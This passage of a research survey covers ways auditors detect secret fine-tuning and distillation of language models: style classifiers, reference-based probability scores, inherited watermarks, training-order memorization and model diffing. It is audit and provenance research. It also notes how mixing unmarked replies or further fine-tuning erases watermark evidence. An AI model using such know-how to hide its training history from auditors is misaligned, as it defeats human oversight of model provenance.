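The first comparison produced the average accuracies mentioned earlier, about 60% for Llama and 70% for Qwen. The second was much harder, averaging only 51.5% for Llama and 56.5% for Qwen, partly because neighbouring versions are never more than 0.2 apart in strength. Qwen's neighbouring versions differed most at intermediate strengths and became harder to separate again near full strength, even though their distance from the base model kept growing.

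The smallest fine-tune an auditor can detect this way depends on the number of replies. If errors are independent and the classifier is right on 60% of single replies, a majority vote needs about 65 replies to be right 95% of the time. At 56.5% it needs about 160, and at 51.5% about 3,000. An auditor who doesn't have a ready-made classifier can train one on replies from the served model and the reference, then check whether it beats 50% on new prompts. Each comparison by Modarres and colleagues used 1,598 replies, and random guessing on that many would score within 2.5 points of 50% about 95% of the time. A single experiment of this size would therefore usually miss the difference between neighbouring Llama versions.

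If a provider altered a model a little every week, an auditor who compared each week's replies with the previous week's might see only noise each time. The auditor should keep the original replies and compare each new set with them.

The experiment doesn't show how few training examples leave a detectable trace. Scaling down a finished add-on shrinks every part of the change equally, whereas the model might have learned something different in a shorter training run. Both datasets were also mathematical. For very light training, token probabilities are still the more sensitive test.

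### Same data, different style

Models can write differently enough to be told apart even when they were trained on the same data. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, tested this by training models from scratch and removing one difference at a time. With six published 7-billion-parameter models, a neural classifier identified the source of a text 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. With three models of different sizes trained on identical data, accuracy was 55.6%, against 33.3% by chance. They then trained three models of the same size on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The classifier was still right 46.1% of the time, and a method based on simple word counts was right 44.5% of the time, again against 33.3% by chance.

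These differences faded with longer training, as the models converged on the same data, but fine-tuning is short, so they can remain. When Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned one model three times on the same instruction dataset, shuffling it differently each time, the classifier could tell the three apart with 40.3% accuracy. That is only seven points above chance, but an auditor who collects thousands of replies will notice it, and could then accuse a developer of adding secret data when the developer had only run the same job again.

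A model's starting weights also leave a trace. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random tokens to untrained models. A GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights predicted one token for up to 10.2% of the inputs, far above the 0.002% or so that an even spread across its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give. With a different seed, the most frequently predicted token was different. They propose that the network's layers push the internal representations of all inputs towards a common direction, which the random starting weights determine, and that the final layer then makes certain tokens more likely based on that direction.

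*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this bias to test whether one model descends from another. The test feeds both models random inputs, finds the outputs that both score lowest, and checks whether the two models' scores for those outputs rise and fall together across inputs. The match between a trained model and its starting point is tiny, with a correlation of around 0.006 in one example, but consistent enough for a statistical test. An auditor who sees only text can't use this method, because it needs logits or activations. It can confirm which base model someone started from, but it wouldn't reveal fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model keeps its base model's seed.

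Training data affects a model's writing more than random variation in training does. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier trained to tell several web-text collections apart. Given text written by models trained on those collections, it could often identify which collection each model had learned from. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. When they instead fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's replies and one on Gemma's, a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

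So the size of the difference is informative, though its existence isn't. If single replies can be told apart almost perfectly, random seeds alone are unlikely to be the reason. If the separation is weak, the auditor needs to know how much two innocent training runs would differ. An auditor with the base model's weights can measure this by fine-tuning the model several times on one ordinary dataset, with the data in a different order each time, and comparing the results.

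Sampling settings can affect outputs too. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 41 models in *DistDNA* and found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 changed a model's outputs about as much as switching to another model in its family. Sun and colleagues had seen almost no effect, but they classified single replies. A lower temperature mainly makes repeated replies to the same prompt more alike, which can't be seen in a single reply. Hu and colleagues therefore stored reference replies at several settings for each of 115 models. With four replies to each of 20 prompts, they identified the right model 81.3% of the time by choosing the nearest reference and 89.9% of the time with a trained classifier.

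### When the true source is not on the list

All 115 of those models were on the list. Sun and colleagues instead trained a classifier without Grok and then gave it Grok's replies. It assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. The researchers reasonably read this as a measure of similarity, but an auditor who didn't know that Grok existed would have concluded, with plenty of evidence, that ChatGPT wrote the text.

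New versions of known models cause a milder form of the problem. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions from each of five model families and tested them on the other three. The score for Sun and colleagues' method fell from 99.6% to 72.0%, and to 65.3% when the kind of text and the system prompt also changed. Ko and colleagues propose an alternative similar to Mosteller and Wallace's work on the *Federalist* papers. They train a separate LoRA add-on to imitate each family, then pick the family whose add-on makes the text most probable, limiting how much any single token can count. This method scored 84.3% on new versions and 74.3% on the harder test, but it still has to choose one of the five families.

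An auditor can allow for the answer "none of these" by storing reference fingerprints and rejecting any text too far from all of them. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a method for whole books. A small language model ranks each word by how predictable it was, and the fingerprint records how often a word of one rank follows a word of another. They tested attribution methods on books by ten recent models, withholding one model at a time, and found that existing methods lost as much as 70% of their performance on the withheld model, even with ample training data.

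Rejection works worst when the unknown model is a fine-tuned version of a known one, which is the case that matters here. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested rejection on image generators, 17 known and 10 unknown. The classifier's confidence generally indicated whether an image came from an unknown generator, but it confidently assigned images from fine-tuned versions of known generators to a known relative. Text models seem likely to behave the same way. In *PhantomHunter*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on research abstracts and on questions and answers, then measured the probability each base model assigned to the resulting text. The probability patterns still clustered by model family. An auditor should therefore expect a confident match to the base model whether or not someone has secretly fine-tuned it.

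## Detecting training on another model's outputs

A developer can secretly train a model (the student) on replies collected from a rival's model (the teacher). Modarres and colleagues could still tell such students from their teachers, so an auditor has to look for subtler evidence. The student's style may be closer to the teacher's than to other models'. If the teacher's owner planted a statistical watermark in the replies, the student would inherit it. The owner can also test whether the suspect model's memorization of the teacher's training data reflects the order in which the teacher was trained on it, although this test is better at detecting copied weights than training on copied replies.

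### Resemblance of style

In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained three differently built classifiers to recognise text from four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models) and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. On 200,000 new texts from those families, the classifiers disagreed about 1% of the time. Requiring agreement gave an average false positive rate of 0.04%, compared with 0.22% for the best single classifier.

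Bitton and colleagues then had four other models answer 13,000 prompts. The classifiers never agreed on a model family for Grok-1's replies, and they agreed on only 0.7% of those from Microsoft's phi-4. They assigned 26% of Mixtral's replies to OpenAI and 8.8% to Llama. They also assigned 74.2% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to OpenAI. The researchers, who work for the AI-detection company Copyleaks, call the DeepSeek-R1 result striking but do not settle on a cause.

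The low false positive rate doesn't apply to DeepSeek, which wasn't on the classifiers' list. An auditor would need to know how high a model can score when its developer never used OpenAI's outputs before treating 74.2% as evidence of distillation. The study includes no models known to have been developed without those outputs.

A low score doesn't rule out distillation either. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, cite Microsoft's Phi models as an example of distillation, yet the classifiers could rarely match phi-4 to a model family. If its teacher belonged to one of the four families, the training left no resemblance that the classifiers could detect.

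Two models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same data. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 open models 250 factual prompts and compared the 20 next words that each model ranked highest just before its final layer. The average overlap was 0.48 for models trained separately on identical data, 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases, and 0.22 for models with no known connection. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the first two averages were almost equal (0.35 and 0.33), so shared data still made models at least as similar as shared weights did, although each of those two averages came from only three pairs.

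In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in an existing test that counts how often two models choose the same words. Two separately trained Pythia models scored 0.798, higher than the 0.771 for one of them and its own fine-tuned version. The test's p-value for the unrelated pair was about 0.00001, so an auditor would have wrongly concluded, with great confidence, that one model descended from the other.

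Since late 2022, people have posted a lot of ChatGPT's writing online, so a developer who trains on web pages will pick some of it up without sending OpenAI a request. That could also explain why some models name the wrong maker when asked who built them, since a model that has read "I am ChatGPT" often enough may repeat it. Fine-tuning can also make models write alike, because many developers use the same public datasets and reward the same polite, well-organised answers. One of the prompt collections that Bitton and colleagues used, alpaca-gpt4, comes with answers written by GPT-4. A model trained on this public file might well write like OpenAI's models on those prompts.

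### Comparing a suspect with its earlier version

An earlier version of the suspect helps to rule out some of these explanations. If the likeness comes from old web data, both versions should show it. If it appeared with the latest round of training, distillation becomes more plausible. Rawat and colleagues built a test on this idea, though it needs token probabilities as well as text. For a reply y from a candidate teacher, they compute

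score = ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y)

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, R is the earlier version and S is the suspect. The candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher.

In a made-up example, teacher A's replies have an ℓ of 1.20 under the earlier version and 0.90 under the suspect, while teacher B's have 0.80 and 0.75. B's replies are more probable than A's under the suspect, but they were already more probable before the new training. A's score is 0.30 and B's is 0.05, so the test picks A.

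To test the method, the researchers trained small student models on replies from three teacher models and kept the 19 whose mathematics had improved. The table shows how often each method picked the right teacher from four candidates. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B as teacher | Qwen3-8B as teacher | GPT-OSS-120B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared word sequences | 100% | 33% | 0% |
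| Similarity of embeddings | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Probability under the student alone | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability relative to the earlier version | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough for the relative score to identify the teacher. The score also identified DeepSeek-R1, out of ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven published models known to have been trained on its outputs. But when Rawat and colleagues scored only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, accuracy fell to zero. This is a serious limitation because many closed reasoning models don't show their reasoning.

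Deciding whether there was any teacher at all is harder. Rawat and colleagues conclude that there was one only if the top candidate beats the runner-up by a set margin. When they set the margin using other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 cases, but only 1 of the 7 in which Llama was the teacher. It named no model when they removed the true teacher from the list of candidates. When they set the margin without any students of the teacher in question, the test named the wrong model in 5 of 19 cases.

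The method was also tried on models whose training history is uncertain. Alibaba's QwQ-32B matched DeepSeek-R1 best, and the dates are consistent with training on R1, which came out between QwQ's preview in November 2024 and its final version in March 2025. R1 in turn scored high for OpenAI's o1 and for the QwQ preview. A separate test, based on unusual characters that o1 tends to use, was also positive for R1. However, the effect was more than ten times as large as in models known to have trained on o1's text, so something else, perhaps the much older model used for comparison, probably accounts for part of it.

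The method even ranked DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview as the most likely teachers of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. The researchers used GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, in place of an earlier version of GPT-OSS because no suitable one existed. They present all these results as preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) create the missing comparison group. They train some "shadow" models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on correct answers. They then measure how well each model, including the suspect, predicts the teacher's reasoning, and use the two shadow groups to convert the suspect's score into a p-value. In a pilot with one teacher, the test identified every distilled suspect at the 2% significance level. But a suspect trained on a third model's reasoning might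 also predict the teacher's reasoning better than models trained only on answers, so the test could wrongly flag it as distilled from the teacher.

### Marks planted in the teacher's replies

A model can write like the teacher without having been trained on its outputs. To avoid mistaking this resemblance for evidence of training, the teacher's owner can use a secret key to add a pattern to the teacher's outputs. A model that never learned from the marked text should match this pattern only by chance.

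Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known scheme of this kind in 2023. Before each token, a hash function (a fixed scrambling rule) combines the key with the last few tokens to select a "green list", for example a random half of the vocabulary. The software adds a constant to the logit of every green token, so the model chooses green tokens more often. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens. The scheme was meant to recognise the text itself, but in 2024 Sander and colleagues showed that such text is "radioactive", meaning that students trained on it pick up a weaker preference for green tokens.

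Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, turn this inheritance into a formal test. The owner gives the suspect n pieces of text, has it add one token to each, and calculates the share g of those tokens that are green. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's outputs are independent of the key, in which case g should be close to γ, the green list's share of the vocabulary. A cautious p-value is

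p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

If γ is 0.5 and the suspect model chooses green tokens 52% of the time, a one-sided test on 1,000 tokens gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is weak evidence. With 10,000 tokens, the p-value is about 0.00003.

Xu and colleagues also changed the mark. Adding the same constant to every green token distorts many words that the student would hardly ever use. The owner doesn't know which model the student is, so they use a small stand-in model to estimate which words it is likely to learn. If the stand-in gives token t a probability of q_t, and all green tokens together a probability of L, the change in the teacher's logit is proportional to

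q_t · (1 − L) for a green token, and −q_t · L for any other token

When L is 0.5, a green token with probability 0.4 gets a boost of 0.2, while one with probability 0.001 gets only 0.0005.

The experiment used school mathematics problems, with a DeepSeek model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the stand-in and a Llama model as the student. From text alone, the test caught 55 of 100 students trained on marked replies and wrongly flagged none of 100 others. The older marking method caught 24%. With no false positives in 100 trials, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

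The mark also lowered the teacher's accuracy by at least 13 percentage points or so. The teacher solved 67% of the problems with it (66% with the older mark), compared with around 80% with a weaker setting of the same mark. Few providers would impose that loss on ordinary customers. Xu and colleagues expect owners to mark replies only when a series of requests looks like an attempt to copy the model. If the student's developer then mixes marked and unmarked replies, the evidence weakens.

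Other watermarks leave each token's overall probability unchanged and use the key only to steer the random draw. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) report in *Watermark Basins* that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026. They tested whether 1,200 students of a watermarked DeepSeek model inherited its watermark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Sander and colleagues' method of counting favoured tokens detected 29% of students when the watermark used a window of one token, and 1.3% when it used a window of three.

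Chang and colleagues' own method detected 79% and 45%. It computes the direction in which the weights of a small, fixed model would have to move to make the suspect's replies more probable. It does the same for the teacher's replies under the real key and under each of 999 decoy keys, then removes the directions that unmarked models share. If the suspect's direction is closer to the real key's than to any decoy's, the p-value is 1/1,000.

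The method needs about a million tokens from each suspect model, and the prompts have to match the subject it was trained on. With the three-token window and a false positive rate of 1%, the method detected 83% of students trained on mathematics when the prompts were problems from the collection they had trained on, but only 4% with coding prompts and 1% with general chat. It did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training text carried the watermark, and detected more than 90% of students once 75% did. Quantizing the student to 8 bits or training it further with reinforcement learning had little effect on detection. But further fine-tuning on reasoning text without the watermark reduced detection to roughly chance, even with the one-token window.

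A positive result shows that the suspect model learned from marked text, but its developer could have found that text on the web. If 10% is too little to detect, a few stray web pages are unlikely to explain a positive result. An outside auditor can't run either test without help from the teacher's owner, who holds the key and must have marked the replies before anyone copied them.

### The order of the training data

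A suspect may also resemble another model because its developer took that model's weights and fine-tuned them. The main method of Kuditipudi and colleagues can detect this without any planted mark. It relies on language models remembering recent training examples slightly better than older ones. The researchers call this palimpsestic memorization, after parchments on which earlier writing remains faintly visible under later writing. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so a separately trained model could only by chance give higher probabilities to the examples that the original model saw late.

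In what Kuditipudi and colleagues call the query setting, the owner obtains the suspect's probabilities for passages from the owner's training data and computes

ρ( log[p_suspect(x_i) / p_reference(x_i)], t_i )

Here t_i is the step at which the owner's model saw passage x_i, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Dividing by the probability under an unrelated reference model corrects for some passages being easier to predict than others. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the owner's training run. Because the shuffling was random, the p-value is exact whatever the data contained. Shared web pages therefore can't cause false alarms, as they do in tests of similarity.

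The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard error from zero with 10,000 passages and five with 250,000. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, using 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia and at least a million for OLMo. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. They also found that the documentation of one popular Pythia model almost certainly names the wrong training dataset.

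If the service returns only text, the owner can send the beginning of each passage and check whether the suspect model continues it with the right token. With three million passages and one attempt at each, this gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an unmodified OLMo model.

Sometimes the owner can't send prompts and has only text that somebody else generated, such as an account's posts on social media. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this the observational setting. Their less compute-intensive method counts the phrases that the text shares with each stage of the training data. Even for an unmodified Pythia model, this method needed more than a million tokens to bring the median p-value below 0.05.

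The other method needs far less text but much more computation. The owner repeats the last part of the training run several times, with the data in a new order each time, and checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the repeats. For tiny models trained on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, though the results varied widely because the researchers had only two repeats. In the tiny models, the test lost its power once further fine-tuning used 1% as many documents as the original training run.

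A distilled student isn't strictly independent of its teacher's training run, since the teacher's replies depend on that run. But Kuditipudi and colleagues tested only models that had inherited weights, and even in those models the trace of the training run is very faint. The teacher's replies probably carry too little of it to measure. A clear correlation with the teacher's training run is therefore evidence of copied weights, but the lack of one doesn't rule out distillation.

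### Accusations between laboratories

In January 2025, Axios reported that OpenAI suspected DeepSeek had "inappropriately" used output from OpenAI's models. Bitton and colleagues published their comparison that March. Benzinga wrote that the result suggested DeepSeek may have relied on OpenAI's model without authorisation, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI immediately responded to Benzinga's request for comment.

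More accusations followed in 2026. In February, Reuters reported on a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training its AI by distilling American models. Google said that attackers had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to clone it, and Anthropic published a statement on detecting and preventing distillation attacks.

Rawat and colleagues, who cite these three cases, write that the industry's detection relies mainly on request metadata, linked IP addresses and other signs in the providers' infrastructure. Such records can show that someone collected a large number of replies, but not that a particular model was trained on them. Outsiders can't check these records without the provider's logs. Anyone can measure similarity in style, but that similarity doesn't reveal how the other model's text reached the training data.

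A watermark could connect the two kinds of evidence. If a provider marked its replies to a suspicious group of accounts with a key it used nowhere else, and a rival's model later tested positive for that key, it would be hard to argue that the rival had picked up the style from the open web. The provider would need to deposit the key with a third party beforehand, so nobody could accuse it of trying many keys until one matched.

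## Inferring the subject of the training data from generated text

An auditor may also want to know what the secret training data was about, whether or not it came from another model. If the auditor can list the likely subjects, a classifier can choose among them. Otherwise, a language model can compare the suspect model's replies with the base model's and describe the differences.

### Choosing from a list of subjects

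Rane tested the classifier approach by fine-tuning one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, 36 times with LoRA. The fine-tunes used 18 public datasets, twice each, covering five subjects: medicine, computer code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. All but one run used 1.5 million tokens, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by detecting which dataset was larger.

Each fine-tuned model answered the same 200 neutral prompts in at most 64 tokens. Rane converted each model's answers into 452 numbers. Four describe their length, 64 record how often common tokens appear, and 384 are the average of the answers' sentence embeddings. A logistic regression classifier then used these numbers to pick one of the five subjects.

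The classifier never trained on models fine-tuned on the dataset being tested. To recognise a model trained on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, it had to rely on what it had learned from other medical datasets. In a pilot without this rule, the classifier scored 100%, but a control that randomly reassigned the datasets' subject labels showed that it was only recognising datasets it had already seen. If a classifier still scores well with random labels, it can't be relying on what datasets on the same subject have in common.

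The table gives the results under the stricter rule, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Information given to the classifier | Correct out of 36 | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the add-on's weights | 15 | 42% | 19–64% |
| Activations | 22 | 61% | 42–81% |
| Generated text | 23 | 64% | 42–86% |
| Sentence embeddings of the text alone | 22 | 61% | 39–83% |

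Rane had predicted that the weights would reveal the most and the text the least, but the result was the opposite. The most likely reason is that the weight statistics recorded the size of the changes but not their direction. Adding token probabilities to the text changed only one of 36 predictions and left the accuracy at 64%.

The intervals are wide because Rane calculated them by resampling whole datasets, and there were only 18. For generated text, the interval runs from 0.417 to 0.861. Even the lower end is twice the chance rate, so the text carries information about the subject. But an auditor would be wrong more often than right at 42% accuracy, while 86% would be good enough to direct an investigation. Eighteen datasets are too few to show which figure is closer to the true accuracy, or whether text is really better than activations, since their results differ by one model.

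An auditor would need more datasets, not just more replies, to narrow the interval much. The classifier can only learn how medical training affects a model from the medical datasets it has seen, and there were only three or four datasets per subject.

The result held up in two further checks. When Rane changed the rank of the add-on to 8 or 64, the classifier still identified the subject of 8 out of 10 models from their outputs, and PubMedQA accounted for both errors. When Rane added a third model per dataset, trained on a new sample of it, the classifier was 63% accurate over 54 models. It also named the exact dataset for 98% of these models, provided it had trained on other models fine-tuned on the same dataset. An auditor who suspects a particular dataset should therefore fine-tune a few models on it and compare them with the suspect model, which is likely to be much more accurate than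 guessing the subject.

These results come from one very small model and one kind of fine-tuning, on a computing budget of $30. The five subjects were also very different, and Rane expects similar ones, such as two medical specialties, to be harder to tell apart.

### Meaning matters more than style

Sentence embeddings alone identified 22 of the 36 models, and adding length and token counts identified only one more. Most of the signal seems to come from what the replies are about, so it's a little misleading to say that a model's "style" reveals its training data. The best clues are the kind of topical words that Mosteller and Wallace avoided.

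Inferring the subject of a model's training data differs from identifying which model wrote a text. Sun and colleagues could identify the model from word choice alone, even after shuffling the words. A fine-tuned model can keep most of its base model's writing habits while drifting towards the subject of its new training data.

Embeddings carry some style as well as meaning, though, so the 61% accuracy probably doesn't come from meaning alone. The classifier's most common confusion in Rane's text experiment was between code and mathematics, which accounted for 4 of the 13 errors. Both kinds of training data consist largely of symbolic, step-by-step answers, so the two may have looked alike in form as well as content. A model trained on Hindi might also be identifiable just because it replies in Hindi. One way to measure the contribution of style would be to have another model rewrite every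 reply as plain English prose, then see how much accuracy the classifier loses.

The classifier also needs labelled examples. In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) gave a model fine-tuned on medical data an instruction with no content, and it replied, "Some patients have had no ill effects from these medications". When they grouped models by the embeddings of such replies, without training a classifier, the groups matched the subjects of the training data poorly. Rane suggests that the embeddings contain the subject but vary mainly in other ways.

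### Comparing replies without a list

A classifier with five subject labels has to pick one of them even if the model was trained on something else, such as tax law. To avoid this, an auditor can have a language model describe in free text how the audited model's outputs differ from another model's. *VibeCheck* (2024) was an early method of this kind, and *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested an improved version.

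Both models first answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the two replies and lists how they differ. Software replaces the models' names in these notes with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same group, then converts the notes into embeddings and groups similar ones. Gemini then summarises each group as a testable hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers". The method assigns the hypothesis to the model named in most of the group's notes, or drops it if that model is named in fewer than 65% of them.

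Next comes a test on 500 new prompts. A judge, again Gemini, reads the hypothesis and both replies in random order. It isn't told which model the hypothesis is about, and answers "first", "second" or "neither". This gives two measures:

frequency = (pairs where the judge sees the behaviour) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs where the judge picks the predicted model) / (pairs where the judge sees the behaviour)

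Kempf and colleagues tried this on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One hypothesis was that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The judge saw this behaviour in only 3.4% of the 500 pairs, or about 17, but picked the fine-tuned model every time. A judge choosing at random would pick correctly all 17 times about once in 131,000 attempts.

Reporting frequency and accuracy separately matters here because very different results can get the same combined score. An earlier kind of score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), gives 0.034 for this hypothesis. A behaviour that the judge saw in every pair but matched to the right model only 51.7% of the time would also score 0.034.

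However, the hypothesis didn't mention finance, so the comparison had found a disposition, which is arguably more important, but not the subject of the training data. Kempf and colleagues got closer to the subject with a method adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A second model processes the replies, and a sparse autoencoder splits its activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method looks for features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. It needs only text from the model under investigation, because the activations come from the second model. One hypothesis it produced was that the fine-tuned model promotes aggressive growth strategies, often in business or finance. This hypothesis, which also included an odd claim about pronouns, had an accuracy of 82%.

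The researchers also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found undocumented changes. They confirmed by counting that the share of replies containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing equations in LaTeX, a typesetting format, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The style clearly changed, but this reveals little about the training data, because Google might have trained the newer version on more technical documents or just rewarded it for neat formatting.

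### Why the prompts matter so much

The comparison failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Both methods found only a general loss of quality, with shorter, more repetitive replies. The comparison by Gemini also detected an increase in invented facts, which the autoencoder method missed. These differences were real but were side effects. Short replies are poor evidence of any particular subject, since the fine-tuned Qwen model also became much terser, averaging 68 tokens per reply against 496 for its base model.

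The fine-tuning had worked, in that Gemma assumed a female user when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring out the assumption. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 replies to each of these from both models, and the assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of either model's replies, with no significant difference between them. A larger search, which found 513 more suitable prompts, did no better. The judge was also inconsistent. Two replies about packing for Morocco used "especially for women" in nearly identical ways, but the judge treated one as an assumption about the user and the other as neutral.

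Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use a similar method with stricter statistics. They sort prompts by theme, form a hypothesis for each theme from 20 pairs of replies, and test it on new prompts. They also correct for the number of hypotheses tested, so that on average no more than 5% of those they accept should be false.

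To test the method, researchers gave a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run using prompts on themes meant for other personas. On average, 65% of these unrelated themes revealed the persona, but the share was 86% for a believer in Hinduism, 46% for a supporter of gun rights, and only 10% for an opponent of LGBTQ rights, a view the model seldom expressed even when instructed to.

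Pope and colleagues then changed ten facts in a Llama model by editing its weights. In one edited fact, a man named Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. In another, a different man died in Tajikistan. Afterwards the model kept mentioning Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated replies, and described entertainers as political exiles. An auditor could have guessed roughly what the edits were about from these replies. A standard test of whether the model agrees or disagrees with statements showed almost no change.

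A Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 gave a fainter clue, occasionally using Chinese political language such as the "Chinese Dream". This hints at where the training data came from, but not at its subject, which was reasoning in general.

A subject is harder to identify when the training was meant to remove it. The same researchers examined a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. Prompts about personality and values revealed nothing. Prompts asking the model to complete sentences from Wikipedia showed that it had become vaguer and less accurate, but none of the resulting hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter.

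An auditor with access to token probabilities can look for finer differences. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares how well two models predict each word of existing text, then uses a sparse autoencoder to find groups of similar words, in similar contexts, that one model predicts better. The chat version of Llama 2 predicted the text worse overall than the base version, but better on 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished them, including some typical of conversation. Most of the differences the method finds are small matters of wording or punctuation, so it is better suited to studying style than to identifying the subject of the training data. These differences can still appear in ordinary output. Of eight predicted differences in how often a Llama and an OLMo model use particular strings, six were significant when the models wrote freely. *Diff Mining* (2026) directly compares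 the logits of a fine-tuned model and its base.

### Carrying out the audit

The auditor should first learn what the base model writes about when nobody gives it a topic. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) gave 16 models openings such as "Actually," and let them continue. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time, while Llama models more often wrote literature. An auditor who saw a fine-tuned GPT-OSS model write code unprompted might therefore conclude that someone had fine-tuned it on code, even though its base model does the same.

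The best prompts depend on whether the service accepts raw text. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) recommends openings that commit to no topic, because the base model then has many likely continuations and a small push from fine-tuning can dominate. Kwon and Zou had to send their openings as raw text, because in the normal chat format the output was often just a question about what the user wanted to discuss. With an ordinary chat service, it's better to ask neutral questions that call for a full answer, as Rane did.

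An auditor who can send raw text to a model can also prompt it with the special markers that structure a chat. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), many of the outputs from such prompts were copies or near-copies of training examples. The researchers could check this because the training data was public. An auditor of a secret fine-tune couldn't make that comparison, but if the outputs were mostly questions from patients, the subject would be fairly obvious.

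A quick first test is to compare how often each word appears in the two models' replies. Suppose "dosage" appears in 12 of 2,000 replies from the suspect model and 1 of 2,000 from the base model. If the word were equally likely in both, a split at least this lopsided towards the suspect would happen about 0.17% of the time. An auditor who checks 5,000 words could therefore see as many as eight or nine such splits by chance. To guard against this, the auditor can use half of the prompts to choose the suspicious words and the other half to test them.

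If the base model's weights are available, the auditor can also build a classifier like Rane's by fine-tuning copies of the base model on several datasets for each likely subject, then testing the classifier on datasets not used to train it. The auditor should also fine-tune some copies on ordinary conversation, so that the classifier can label a model "nothing unusual". These copies also show which changes, such as shorter replies, come from fine-tuning in general.

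For the comparison without a list, the auditor should use a wide range of prompts and check every hypothesis on new ones. As a control, the auditor can run the whole procedure on two batches of replies from the base model, where any confirmed difference is a false alarm. Collecting more judgements per hypothesis makes it possible to confirm smaller differences. According to Pope and colleagues, with 135 hypotheses and a strict correction, 80 judgements per hypothesis can confirm only differences with an AUROC of about 0.72 or more, while 400 can confirm differences down to about 0.60. Their tests cost around nine cents per hypothesis, so running more of them is affordable.

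After finding a likely subject, the auditor can ask about it directly and try to learn more about the data. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, inferred properties such as the mix of patients in a medical dataset. One approach, as *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes it, is to have the model generate many texts and calculate

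r = (1/|T|) · Σ_t (share of usable texts from prompt t that have the property)

where T is the set of prompts and a text is usable if a classifier can tell whether it has the property. For example, suppose two prompts ask for a message from a patient. If 60 of 80 usable messages from the first prompt are from women, and 40 of 80 from the second, the estimate is (0.75 + 0.50) / 2, or 62.5% women. The auditor has to put the same prompts to the base model as well. If 62% of the patients it invents are also women, the estimate reveals almost nothing about the training data.

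## Comparing token probabilities with the base model

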